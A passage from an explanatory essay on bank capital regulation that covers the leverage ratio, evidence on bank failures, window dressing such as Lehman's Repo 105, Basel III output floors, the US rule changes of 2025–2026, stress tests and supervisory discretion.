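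The leverage ratio also discourages very safe business. When both limits bind, the algebra implies that a new asset is worth adding only if its margin exceeds 0.17 percent plus 1.83 percent times its risk weight. A government bond with a risk weight of zero therefore has to earn a margin of more than 0.17 percent, whereas any positive margin was enough under the risk-weighted limit alone. Most of the political conflict over the leverage ratio comes from businesses that are safe and large but have margins too thin to clear that kind of hurdle.

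A second limit may also make banks more honest. Acosta Smith and his co-authors cite a 2008 model by the economist Jürg Blum in which a requirement that ignores risk weakens a bank's incentive to hide how risky it is. A bank that understates its risk can lower its total requirement only as far as the leverage ratio allows, so understating it further doesn't reduce the capital the bank must hold.

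### Which ratio predicted failure

Evidence from the financial crisis strengthened the case for the leverage ratio. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, examined about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed a government rescue. Those 37 had started out with significantly lower leverage ratios than the survivors, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. In a statistical model that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

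Haldane and Madouros argue that the cruder measure predicts better, despite using less information, because the refined one overfits. A model with many parameters and little data fits the accidents of its sample. They calculate that a large bank must estimate several million parameters, often from 20 to 30 years of loan records or less than five years of market prices. They compare the leverage ratio to the rule of splitting money equally among all available assets. In one study they cite, that rule beat a mathematically optimized portfolio unless the optimizer had about 250 years of data.

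Arbitrage explains the result at least as well as overfitting does. Thinly capitalized banks that used conduits could report normal risk-weighted ratios while their leverage ratios were visibly low. Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because most banks in 2006 still calculated their ratios with the handful of Basel I weights, which left almost nothing to overfit.

The pattern was similar in a wider sample of 116 large banks in 25 countries, 42 of which failed between 2007 and 2009. The median leverage ratio was 3.5 percent among the failures and 4.7 percent among the survivors. The median risk-weighted ratios were much closer, at 7.9 and 8.3 percent.

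The ranking reversed when Haldane and Madouros examined about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 had failed since 2007. In this sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio was not statistically significant. They suggest that US banks' existing leverage requirement may have pushed them toward riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio reflected, or that small banks may be easier to describe with risk weights.

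A further test by Haldane and Madouros weighs somewhat against the second explanation. They tried to predict failures among the same US banks from five standard indicators of a bank's health. A model combining all five, fitted to samples of 100 banks, did worse than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of liquid assets. So complexity did not improve the predictions even among simple banks, although the test did not compare the two capital ratios directly.

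The first explanation is an example of Goodhart's law, and it limits what we can conclude from the 2006 figures. Most large banks outside the United States faced no leverage requirement before the crisis, so they had little reason to manage their leverage ratios. Among the large banks too, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well in the United States than elsewhere.

In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio was a better predictor than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, while both mattered for smaller ones. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that the better predictor depended on how likely a crisis was. These findings favor using both ratios over replacing one with the other.

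The Building Societies Association, which represents British mortgage lenders owned by their members, objected that some banks that failed in the crisis had not been highly leveraged. That is true, and no minimum leverage ratio would have caught them. The association's members hold mostly mortgages with low risk weights, so a leverage ratio constrains them most. British regulators replied that such lenders are also the most exposed to small errors in the weights. If a bank's average weight is 10 percent and the right figure is 15, its capital is a third too low. The same 5-point error at an average weight of 50 percent would leave it only about a tenth too low.

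### What banks did under the new ratio

Two groups of researchers tested whether the leverage ratio led banks to take more risk, as the two-asset example predicts. Both found that it did, by a modest amount.

Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang compared European banks before and after the Basel Committee announced the new ratio at the end of 2009. Banks below the 3 percent level raised their risk-weighted assets by about 1.5 to 2.5 percent of total assets more than they otherwise would have. The researchers then used records of European banks in distress from 2005 to 2014 to estimate how capital and risk-taking each affect the chance of distress. For a highly leveraged bank, the benefit of more capital was roughly ten times the harm from more risk. In their simulations, a minimum of 3, 4 or 5 percent made such banks less likely to get into distress, even if the banks took on three times the extra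 risk the researchers had measured.

The simulation assumes that an old statistical relationship will still hold under a new rule. It also measures risk by risk-weighted assets, so it misses any risk that the weights miss. The accompanying theoretical model assumes that banks report their risk truthfully. Acosta Smith and colleagues say that allowing for manipulation would strengthen the case for the leverage ratio, which is plausible given Blum's argument.

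*Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) used better data to test the American version of the Basel III ratio, called the supplementary leverage ratio. Regulators settled how to calculate it in September 2014, and it took effect in January 2018. The paper compared the 15 large banks subject to the ratio with the 18 next largest. At the end of 2013, all 15 exceeded their risk-weighted requirement by at least two percentage points, but six were below the leverage requirement they would soon face.

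After September 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the other banks. This suggests a shift toward risk, because investors demand higher yields on riskier securities. Banks could have raised their average yield just by selling safe bonds, so the researchers also followed individual securities. They found that the banks closest to the leverage limit had increased their holdings of high-yielding securities by 8 percent relative to the comparison group. These banks were therefore buying riskier securities, and they began more than three years before the rule took effect.

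Lending did not become riskier. *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020), a summary of the research on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, suggests that a bank can add a given amount of risk more cheaply and predictably by buying securities than by finding new borrowers. A supervisor who looked for the effect in the obvious place, the loan book, would have missed it.

Some of this evidence is fragile. The covered banks were on average almost eight times as large as the others. When Choi and colleagues allowed the effect of size to change after 2014, the rise in the covered banks' risk-weighted assets disappeared, but the increase in their holdings of high-yielding securities remained. The researchers could also match yields to only about two fifths of the banks' securities by value.

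The American study found no clear rise in the banks' overall risk of default, apparently because the most constrained banks had also raised their capital. It found no fall either, and concluded that the rule had limited leverage without making the banks safer overall. This is less favorable than the European result. However, the European finding about safety comes from a simulation, while the American one compares real banks, though over a few calm years when a safety benefit would have been hard to see.

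### Shrinking for a day

A bank can also satisfy a ratio by being smaller on the day the ratio is measured. The best-known case is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse in September 2008 set off the worst phase of the crisis. Lehman used repos, short-term loans in which the borrower hands over securities and promises to buy them back. Accountants normally treat a repo as borrowing, so the securities stay on the borrower's balance sheet. In a deal it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 for every 100 of cash and argued that this made the deal a sale.

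Lehman used the cash to repay other debts just before the end of a quarter, so both its assets and debts shrank in its published accounts. A few days later it borrowed again and took the securities back. It moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet this way at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. The Basel III ratio did not yet exist, so Lehman was managing the leverage that investors and rating agencies saw. The same method works on any ratio that depends on one day's figures.

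A bank whose lending is short-term can shrink its balance sheet for a reporting date without an accounting trick. If it lends overnight against government bonds, it can let the loans lapse on the last day of the quarter and make them again the next morning, losing only a day or two of a thin margin. European banks that had to meet the leverage ratio only on reporting dates had a strong incentive to do this, and repo lending dropped at quarter-ends and then recovered. *Regulatory arbitrage*, an opinion piece on the trade news site Risk.net, described a European Union plan to make banks meet the ratio on average across each quarter.

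Suppose a bank with capital of 8 normally has 320 of assets but can cut them to 240. If it does so for the reporting date, it reports a leverage ratio of 3.3 percent, above the 3 percent minimum. If the ratio uses average assets instead, shrinking for five days out of 90 lowers the average only to about 316, and the ratio is 2.5 percent. To reach 3 percent, the bank would have to bring the average down to 267 by staying at 240 for 60 of the 90 days, so it would actually be smaller for most of the period. Averaging works because it makes reporting a smaller balance sheet cost about as much as having one.

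Haldane and Madouros recall an older remedy for window dressing. In 1869, US authorities began asking banks for reports on unannounced dates. Averaging removes the need to keep dates secret, but it requires reliable daily records, which no regulator could have collected then.

The largest US banks also face a capital surcharge based on indicators of how much damage their failure would do. Many of these indicators have depended on year-end figures. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (March 2026) would replace certain year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values, to reduce temporary adjustments at year-end. Kress and his co-authors oppose most of the March package but do not object to this part.

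The Risk.net piece argues that regulators should sometimes treat such evasion as a warning, because banks that go to this trouble over government bond repos may be trying to preserve a useful business that the ratio has made unprofitable. It also concedes the main counterargument, that a low-risk business in huge volumes can cause widespread losses when a rare problem occurs. Averaging stops banks from hiding their repo lending, which makes the lending more expensive, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

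### The exemption of 2020 and the cut of 2025

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, investors rushed to sell US government bonds (Treasuries), and the dealers who normally buy them held back. Several of the biggest dealers belong to large banks. On April 1 the Federal Reserve let the parent companies of banks leave Treasuries and deposits at the Fed out of the supplementary leverage ratio for a year. Regulators extended similar relief to the banks themselves in May. Both exemptions expired on schedule at the end of March 2021.

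The exemption in effect gave the exempt assets a risk weight of zero, although the rule was meant to have no risk weights. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, pointed out in a comment on the rule that the exemption would let banks become more leveraged, and that each further exclusion would make the ratio more like the complicated rules it was supposed to back up. Treasuries almost never default, but their prices can fall sharply when interest rates rise.

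Regulators made a lasting change in November 2025. Since 2018, the eight largest US banking groups had needed a supplementary leverage ratio of 5 percent, and their bank subsidiaries had needed 6 percent to count as well capitalized. The new rule requires 3 percent plus half of one version of the bank's surcharge. This lowered the groups' requirement to about 3.9 percent on average from April 1, 2026. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced that the subsidiaries' requirement would be at most 4 percent.

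The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC make the case for the cut in *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025). The three federal bank regulators argue that a leverage ratio should be a backstop, a limit that matters only when risk weights fail. It had instead become a tighter limit than the risk-weighted requirement for many of the largest groups and most of their bank subsidiaries. A bank bound by the leverage ratio can replace a safe asset with a risky one without needing more capital, and it has reason to avoid trading Treasuries, which is safe but earns little. The regulators wanted the banks to have room for that trading without another emergency exemption. They refused requests to exclude Treasuries from the ratio permanently, so it still treats all exposures broadly alike.

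In the two-asset example, a 5 percent minimum caps the bank's assets at 160, and it holds about 95 in loans and 65 in securities. If the minimum drops to 3.9 percent, it holds about 92 in loans and 113 in securities. All of the increase goes to securities, the safer asset, as the regulators would expect. But the cut is harmless only to the extent that the risk weights are right. If the securities are 20 percent as risky as the loans instead of 7 percent, the bank's true risk rises from about 108 to 115 on the same capital.

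In *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025) listed among the costs that banks could increase their leverage through exposures that the risk weights do not fully capture, but they judged the benefits to be larger. Required capital would fall by only $13 billion at the holding companies, less than 2 percent, because the risk-weighted requirement would still apply. It would fall by $219 billion at the bank subsidiaries, but the groups would have to keep almost all of that money within the organization.

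Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, voted against the rule. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, put the reduction at the bank subsidiaries at 28 percent and doubted that it would help the Treasury market. Treasury trading happens mainly in separate broker-dealer companies, while most of the capital relief goes to the banks. Banking groups could use the spare capital for more profitable activities or pay it out to shareholders. If they used up the extra capacity in normal times, they would have none left in a panic, when their own risk limits would hold them back anyway.

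Barr's other objection concerns arbitrage. Under the leverage ratio alone, the holding companies' requirement would fall by about $209 billion, but the risk-weighted rule limits the reduction to $13 billion. A bank that finds ways to lower its risk-weighted assets can now get part of the remaining reduction, whereas under the old leverage ratio it would have gained little. Barr wrote that the largest banks had recently been consistently lowering their average risk weights.

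Some commenters on the proposal suggested that if the leverage ratio was binding too often, regulators could make it a backstop again by raising the risk-weighted requirement. That would have removed the incentive to swap safe assets for risky ones, and it wouldn't have allowed more leverage. The agencies instead lowered the leverage ratio, and four months later proposed to lower the risk-weighted requirement as well. Kress and his co-authors object that the second proposal undermines the premise of the first cut, that risk-weighted requirements would keep constraining the banks.

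There is little early evidence on where the money goes. According to Kress and his co-authors, the largest US banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026, when they could adopt the new ratio early. The buybacks fit Barr's prediction, but high profits or expected changes to other rules could also explain them.

### Has the ratio held up?

Of the three tests for a regulatory response, the leverage ratio does best on the cost of evasion. A bank can cheaply replace safe assets with risky ones, but it soon reaches the risk-weighted limit. It can also cheaply hide assets for a day, unless the rule uses averages. Once it has run out of these options, it has to raise capital or do less business, which is the purpose of the rule. The only other way to avoid the limit is to get the definition of capital or exposure changed, and a bank needs a regulator's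 help for that.

The leverage ratio reduced the arbitrage it targeted, but only partly. A bank that obeys it cannot hold 1,429 of securities on capital of 8, but arbitrage is still possible while a bank's ratio is above the minimum. Kress and his co-authors report that the average ratio at the eight largest US groups fell from 7 percent in 2016 to about 6 percent, mostly before the pandemic, as the banks expanded without adding capital in proportion. The evidence that banks became safer is weaker, because it rests mostly on the European simulation.

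Political pressure has weakened the leverage ratio more than evasion has. US regulators suspended part of the ratio in the first market panic after it took effect, and cut it permanently within eight years. The ratio is unusually vulnerable to this pressure because it requires the most capital relative to risk for the safest business. The banks' complaint is therefore partly true, and in the case of Treasuries, the government both writes the rule and benefits as a borrower from relaxing it.

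## Floors under models, and rules that remove models

A leverage ratio limits the harm from a model that understates risk, without requiring regulators to examine the model. Regulators can also restrict the model directly, by capping how much it can lower a bank's capital requirement or by removing it from the calculation. The Basel Committee did some of each in 2017. In March 2026 US regulators proposed to remove models for lending but keep them for trading, without Basel III's floor on the requirements that models produce.

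### How an output floor works

Under Basel III's output floor, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets once with its approved models and once with the standardized approach. It then uses:

Risk-weighted assets = the larger of the modeled figure and 72.5% of the standardized figure

The table shows three banks that each have a standardized figure of 100, and so a floor of 72.5.

| Modeled figure | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required at 8% | Capital saved if the modeled figure falls by another 10 |
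|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 72.5 | 5.8 | 0 |
| 40 | 72.5 | 5.8 | 0 |

The bank at 40 gains nothing from having a more flattering model than the bank at 60, but the bank at 90 still gains from flattery until it reaches 72.5. In the Committee's table, reporting a probability of default (PD) of 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent lowers a company loan's weight from 92 to 70 percent. If a bank held only such loans, at a standardized weight of 100 percent, the floor would reverse just 2.5 points of that 22-point reduction. The floor also applies when a low weight is accurate. A bank that really did lend only to companies with a PD of 0.03 percent would have to hold about five times as much capital as its accurate weight of 14 percent requires.

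Once the floor binds, the bank has reason to optimize against the standardized weights instead. Suppose it can lend 100 to a solid firm at a margin of 1, with a modeled weight of 50 percent, or to a weak firm at a margin of 2, with a modeled weight of 130 percent. Both loans have a standardized weight of 100 percent. If the model sets the requirement, the loans need capital of 4 and 10.4, and the solid loan earns more per unit of capital. If the floor sets it, each loan needs 5.8, and the weak loan earns twice as much per unit of capital. The flat weight of 1988 had the same problem. Here the shift toward weak loans is limited, because each one raises the modeled requirement, and once that reaches the floor, the model sets the requirement again.

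The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a high modeled figure for one portfolio can offset a low one for another. Suppose two portfolios each have a standardized figure of 100, and the models give 110 for one and 40 for the other. The modeled total of 150 exceeds the floor of 145, so the floor does not raise the 40.

### Input floors and bans

An input floor is a minimum value for one of a model's parameters. Basel III raised the minimum PD for company loans from 0.03 to 0.05 percent, which lifts the lowest weight in the Committee's table from 14 to about 20 percent. An input floor applies to each loan separately, so a bank cannot offset one loan against another. But it only affects loans that a bank reports as almost free of risk. A bank that reports a PD of 0.5 percent when the true PD is 1 percent is still reporting ten times the minimum.

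The 2017 agreement banned models outright for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, lawsuits and failed systems. It also stopped banks from estimating the loss given default on loans to large companies and other banks, although they may still estimate the probability of default. Banks can no longer bias the banned estimates in their favor, but the capital formula also loses the knowledge that went into them. The German evidence suggests that banks know a good deal about their borrowers.

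### Earlier floors

Basel II began with a temporary floor on the capital requirements of banks that used models. Over its first years, the floor fell from 95 to 90 to 80 percent of the Basel I requirement. The Committee meant to retire it but kept it at 80 percent in 2009, after the crisis had reduced confidence in models.

The floor had little success. Countries calculated it in different ways, and it made banks maintain an obsolete set of weights. The EU applied it during much of the period when, as Behn and colleagues found, German banks' models understated probabilities of default. Either the floor did not bind those banks, or they cared about published ratios that left it out.

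The United States adopted a stricter version. The Collins Amendment, a section of the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, bars regulators from setting a large bank's risk-based requirement below the one that applies to banks generally. Regulators therefore require the largest banks to calculate their capital ratios with both their own models and the standardized approach, and to satisfy the stricter result. This amounts to a floor of 100 percent, so a model could raise a bank's requirement but never lower it. All three banks in the table would have risk-weighted assets of 100.

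The 2017 agreement set the floor at 72.5 percent. The Committee had consulted the year before on a range of 60 to 90 percent, so the number is better read as a bargain between countries than as a measurement of model error.

### Europe and Britain

Under the Committee's original timetable, the floor was to start at 50 percent in 2022 and reach 72.5 percent in 2027. The EU's floor started at 50 percent in January 2025, rose to 55 percent in 2026, and is due to reach 72.5 percent in 2030. Britain postponed its version three times and now plans to start on January 1, 2027, with the full floor in 2030.

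Some of the EU's transitional reliefs make the floor depend on the bank's own estimates again. A company without a credit rating normally has a standardized risk weight of 100 percent. Until the end of 2032, an EU bank may use 65 percent when calculating the floor if it estimates the company's PD at 0.5 percent or less. With the floor at 72.5 percent, that lowers the floor on a loan of 100 from 72.5 to about 47. The relief therefore gives a bank whose honest estimate is 0.6 percent a reason to shade it to 0.5, even though the floor should have made shading pointless.

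Until the end of 2029, EU banks can also cap the increase from the floor at 25 percent of their modeled figure. In 2026, a bank with a standardized figure of 100 has a floor of 55. If its modeled figure is 40, the cap lets it use 50 instead. If it lowers its modeled figure to 36, it can use 45. The cap gives the most relief to the bank with the lowest modeled figure, and gives that bank a reason to lower it further.

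Britain dealt with unrated companies more evenhandedly. A British bank can get permission to use a risk weight of 65 percent for those it judges to be investment grade, but it must then use 135 percent for the rest. The capital requirement still depends on the bank's judgment, but the bank cannot apply that judgment only where it lowers the requirement.

The official estimates differ widely. In October 2024 the European Banking Authority estimated from end-2023 data that the completed reforms would raise EU banks' minimum Tier 1 requirement by 7.8 percent once all the reliefs end in 2033. A month earlier Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority put the increase for major British banks at less than 1 percent by 2030. Both figures cover the whole package, not just the floor, and assume that banks do not rearrange their business in response.

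### The US proposals of March 2026

For the largest US banks, the March proposals would replace the double calculation, and the models used for credit and operational risk, with a single formula called the expanded risk-based approach. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) argued in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a memo to the Federal Reserve's board, that the modeled approaches had added complexity and burden without matching benefits. They judged the new formula simpler, more consistent across banks and, on balance, more robust.

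Even without a model, the operational risk charge would depend on a proxy, since it would use a bank's income and expenses to represent its volume of business. According to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had misgivings about applying so precise a weight to something so hard to quantify. The charge would be lower for some activities, such as investment management, so a bank would gain by classifying more of its income under them. The weight on a company loan would also depend partly on the bank's own assessment of the company, as staff explained in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026). A bank would therefore still gain by placing a doubtful company in the better category, although understating the company's probability of default by a tenth of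 a point would no longer help.

Banks would keep their models for market risk. The proposal departs furthest from the 2017 agreement here, because it has no output floor and uses the standardized figure as a cap, so a bank whose models give a higher figure may use the standardized one. The table applies each design to a single portfolio with a standardized figure of 100.

| Modeled figure | Basel III floor | Double calculation | Standardized figure as a cap |
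|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 60 | 72.5 | 100 | 60 |
| 40 | 72.5 | 100 | 40 |

A cap lets the bank benefit from whichever calculation errs in its favor, even if nobody manipulates either one. Suppose the correct figure for a portfolio is 100, and each method independently gives 80 or 120 with equal probability. A bank that must use the larger figure gets 110 on average, while one that may use the smaller figure gets 90.

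US rules had no full standardized calculation for market risk. The proposal would introduce one, so it would not take an existing floor away from trading models. The agencies describe the calculation as a fallback for cases where models or data are poor. Aiken and colleagues add that good models capture risk more accurately, and that the proposal recognizes diversification across positions more fully than the Basel standard does. A standardized formula that leaves out offsets between positions can overstate the risk of a well-hedged portfolio, in which case a floor would penalize hedging. This is a fair reason for a low floor but hardly explains a cap, because a bank's own model already accounts for its hedges.

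Barr (2026) voted against all three proposals. *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements. One would reduce the extra capital that Basel III requires when a bank models a risk with too little price data. Another would give all securitizations the preferential treatment that Basel III reserves for those that meet standards of structure and transparency. Kress and his co-authors, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, object that such changes cut capital where risks are hardest to see and easiest to exploit, and they expect banks to move risk to wherever data is scarce.

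Kress's group and Barr both want to keep two calculations, for somewhat different reasons. The group would restore the comparison between models and standardized weights, as a safeguard against error and gaming. Barr suggests that the largest banks could keep calculating the existing standardized approach alongside the new formula, which would be little extra work. Neither the existing approach nor the new formula uses a model for lending, but they assess risk differently. A bank subject to both would need to find an asset that both get wrong, rather than just the asset whose weight is most wrong under one formula.

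The agencies expect a modest effect on capital. The new formula would raise the largest banks' core equity requirements by 1.4 percent, while changes to their surcharge would lower them by 3.8 percent. Including proposed changes to the stress tests, some of which the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized in September, the requirements would fall by 4.8 percent in total. Staff told the board that the lower requirements could raise the probability of bank failures and crises, but by an immaterial amount. Kress and his co-authors reply that the estimates assume banks' balance sheets stay fixed, whereas banks will shift toward assets whose risk weights are low for their return. Given the past forty years, such a shift is very likely, though nobody can say how large it would be.

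Supporters emphasize lending. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects the new weights to improve returns on mortgages and bring banks back to a market they had pulled away from. Others complain of "gold plating", meaning US rules that exceed the Basel minimum, which they say puts American banks at a disadvantage. Kress and his co-authors point out that US banks have earned higher returns on equity than European ones for more than a decade despite higher requirements. This shows that strict rules did not cripple American banks, but the rules may still have cost them something, because they also had a stronger economy to lend to.

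The agencies had not adopted final rules by December 6, 2026, when *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's board had scheduled its vote for December 10. It was therefore still undecided whether the final rules would keep the cap on market risk.

### Do floors work?

Once a floor binds, a bank cannot lower its capital requirement by having its models understate risk further. This follows from arithmetic alone. There is little evidence so far on how often floors bind or how banks respond when they do. The EU's floor has been in force for less than two years, at levels that probably leave many models unaffected.

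The double calculation has been in use longer. It may be why Jin and colleagues found no sign that US banks short of capital reported lower PDs, but their study was not designed to test floors, and closer supervision could have had the same effect. The old Basel I floor, by contrast, did not stop German banks' models from understating risk. A floor at 100 percent of the current standardized figure may therefore work where a lower floor with an outdated base did not, but two cases are too few to establish that.

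Floors and bans do not make evasion much harder. Under either, a bank can still choose assets whose standardized weights are too low, or buy protection on loans whose weights are too high. It can also keep losses out of the other half of the ratio, its reported capital. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, used no internal models for its capital requirement. According to Kress and his co-authors, it moved billions of dollars of securities into an accounting category called held to maturity, where a bank records them at historical cost. Rising interest rates cut the securities' value, but the bank's reported capital stayed strong. Research by Kim, Kim and Ryan, which Kress and his co-authors cite, shows that banks routinely use this category to reduce capital charges. The March proposals would make more banks deduct unrealized losses on securities they class as available for sale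 but would leave the held-to-maturity category unchanged, which may encourage more relabeling.

Floors have held up worst under political pressure. Banks with the lowest modeled figures lose the most from a floor. They are often large mortgage lenders whose low figures are partly justified, so they have a good case to bring to a finance ministry. The EU responded with relief measures that last until 2032. US regulators went further and proposed a cap. Barr warned that dropping the floor would encourage other countries to do the same. The EU had already postponed its market risk rules twice while waiting to see what the United States would do.

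The US double calculation has lasted longer, probably because Congress wrote its principle into law, so regulators could not simply suspend it in a panic as they did part of the leverage ratio. But the Collins Amendment fixes only the relation between two requirements, and regulators can still lower the one that serves as the floor. According to the Federal Reserve, the March package would cut the standardized weight on company loans from 100 to 95 percent, and the weight on assets without a category of their own from 100 to 90 percent. Barr observed that the revised standardized approach adopts the parts of the large-bank formula that lower risk weights and mostly omits those that raise them.

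## Judgment and surprise: supervisors and stress tests

Banks can read rules such as the leverage ratio and the output floor before they decide what to lend and buy, but a supervisor with discretion can wait to see what a bank does and then demand more capital. Basel II formalized this power in 2004. Pillar 1 set minimum capital by formula. Under Pillar 2, a bank also had to assess how much capital it needed for all its risks, and its supervisor reviewed the assessment and could require more than the Pillar 1 minimum.

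Pillar 2 covers risks that the formulas leave out or measure badly, such as loans concentrated in one industry or losses on long-term assets when interest rates rise. If the formula requires capital of 8 but half of a bank's loans are to shipping companies, the supervisor can require 10. Because nobody has written this requirement down, the bank can't search it for loopholes ahead of time or easily tell whether its rivals get the same treatment.

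### From emergency measure to formula

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after an imagined recession. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes the first American stress test, which Barr saw from inside the US Treasury. In early 2009, investors could not tell which large banks were sound. Regulators assumed a deeper recession than forecasters expected, estimated the losses of 19 institutions and published each result. Ten of them had to raise $75 billion in total within six months, and nine of those found private investors. The test helped restore confidence, but so did the government's standing offer to supply any capital that investors would not.

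The Federal Reserve made the exercise annual from 2011. It estimated most losses with its own models and also judged how well each bank planned its capital. If a bank did badly on either count, the Federal Reserve could restrict its dividends and share buybacks. In 2020 it turned the test result into a requirement:

Stress capital buffer = fall in the capital ratio during the test + one year of planned dividends

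The buffer cannot be less than 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio drops from 12 to 8.5 percent in the test and it plans dividends worth 0.5 percent, it needs a buffer of 4 percent on top of its minimum.

At the same time, the Federal Reserve stopped blocking banks' payouts for poor planning, a judgment the banks had called subjective. Barr now thinks the 2020 changes made the tests less valuable because they left the Federal Reserve less room to consider each bank's particular circumstances.

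### The case for moving second

The fullest argument for discretion comes from Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation*. It has five steps:

1. Regulators cannot foresee every risk, so any rule they write in advance will be incomplete.
2. Banks choose their business after reading the rule, and they favor whatever it treats too lightly.
3. Banks will adapt to a further fixed rule in the same way.
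4. What banks do under a rule shows regulators where it is wrong.
5. Regulators should therefore leave part of the requirement open and fill it in once they have seen how banks respond.

They use the stress test for the last step. For a bank limited by its capital ratio after the test, the capital needed for a loan is roughly a fixed part (6 percent times the risk weight) plus the losses assumed over the test's two years, minus the loan's income over the same period. The table gives their estimates from the 2017 test.

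| Per 100 of lending | Company loans | Home mortgages | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed part | 6.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Assumed losses | 7.3 | 3.3 | 15.8 |
| Income after costs | 4.6 | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| Capital needed | 8.7 | 1.1 | 5.8 |

Suppose banks rush into mortgages, and supervisors suspect that the risk weight misses some of the risk. If the next stress test assumes mortgage losses of 8.3 instead of 3.3, the capital needed rises from 1.1 to 6.1 with no change to the risk weight. Greenwood and colleagues would look for such cases wherever growth or profits are surprisingly high. They suggest identifying the 20 best-paid managers and traders at each big bank every year and testing the positions they run. The people responsible for JPMorgan's London Whale positions were among the best paid at the bank.

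The first step is true, but some rules are much more complete than others. Spain and Portugal stopped conduits with a fixed rule that required whoever bore the loss to hold capital, and their supervisors did not have to improvise when the boom came.

There is plenty of evidence that banks adapt to capital rules, but less that they adapted to the stress test. Greenwood and colleagues found that among 13 large US banks, those with a high ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets in 2012 tended to lower it by 2016, and those with a low ratio tended to raise it. This would happen if each bank moved toward the business that its tightest limit penalized least. But earlier work they cite, by Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, found little link between a bank's loan growth and the gap between the Federal Reserve's loss estimates and the bank's own. Perhaps banks did not try to exploit the test, or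 perhaps they knew too little about the models to do so.

The weakest claim is that another fixed rule won't help. In the earlier example of a bank with capital of 8, adding a leverage ratio cut its true risk from 286 to 123. Greenwood and colleagues would rather raise the risk weights that look too low. If regulators raised the weight on the securities from 7 to 20 percent, the bank would hold only loans, and its true risk would fall to 100, the amount its capital is meant to cover. This is better than the leverage ratio, but regulators have to know which weight is wrong.

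They also object that applying several limits at once distorts competition. By their estimate, Wells Fargo needed $10.50 of capital for every $100 of credit card loans and Goldman Sachs needed $2.80, because a different limit constrained each bank. Lending could therefore move to banks that know less about it. They still favor keeping a loose leverage ratio as a backstop, because their own remedy was untested.

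Banks' behavior often reveals a faulty rule. The growth of conduits after the 2004 exemption was visible at the time, and India's central bank raised its risk weight on commercial real estate after seeing a surge in lending. But seeing the problem helps only if supervisors are willing to act, and the evidence on their willingness is mixed.

### Same bank, different examiner

Federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank. Neither the bank nor the supervisor chose the timing, so differences between banks can't easily explain the results.

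Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors partly undid this by upgrading more often. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios. Tougher examiners probably made banks admit to losses sooner, since a change of examiner does not make loans go bad. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, although comparing different states gives weaker evidence than comparing the same bank under different supervisors.

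Agarwal and colleagues suggested in their 2012 draft that local industry's influence explained some of the leniency, but in the published version they found no support for self-interest as a cause, including the hope of a later job in banking. State supervisors gave more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Lenient supervision can evidently come from people trying to do their job well, which makes it harder to prevent than corruption.

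In November 2014, the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the euro area's largest banks. Haselmann, Singla and Vig, in *Supranational Supervision* (2022), compared loans that different banks made to the same companies. Banks under the central supervisor had to hold more capital for these loans than banks under national supervisors, who had been favoring their larger banks. Central supervision removed that favoritism, but the banks' risk models also became less informative, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that national authorities still supervised.

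### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, roughly tripled its assets between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about a fifth of its value once new bonds pay 4 percent. By the end of 2022, the securities the bank classed as held to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had recorded, while its equity was about $16 billion. Those losses did not count against its regulatory capital.

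On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a loss on other securities and a plan to raise capital. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. Kress and his co-authors conclude that a bank's capital requirement should also reflect how quickly it could lose its funding.

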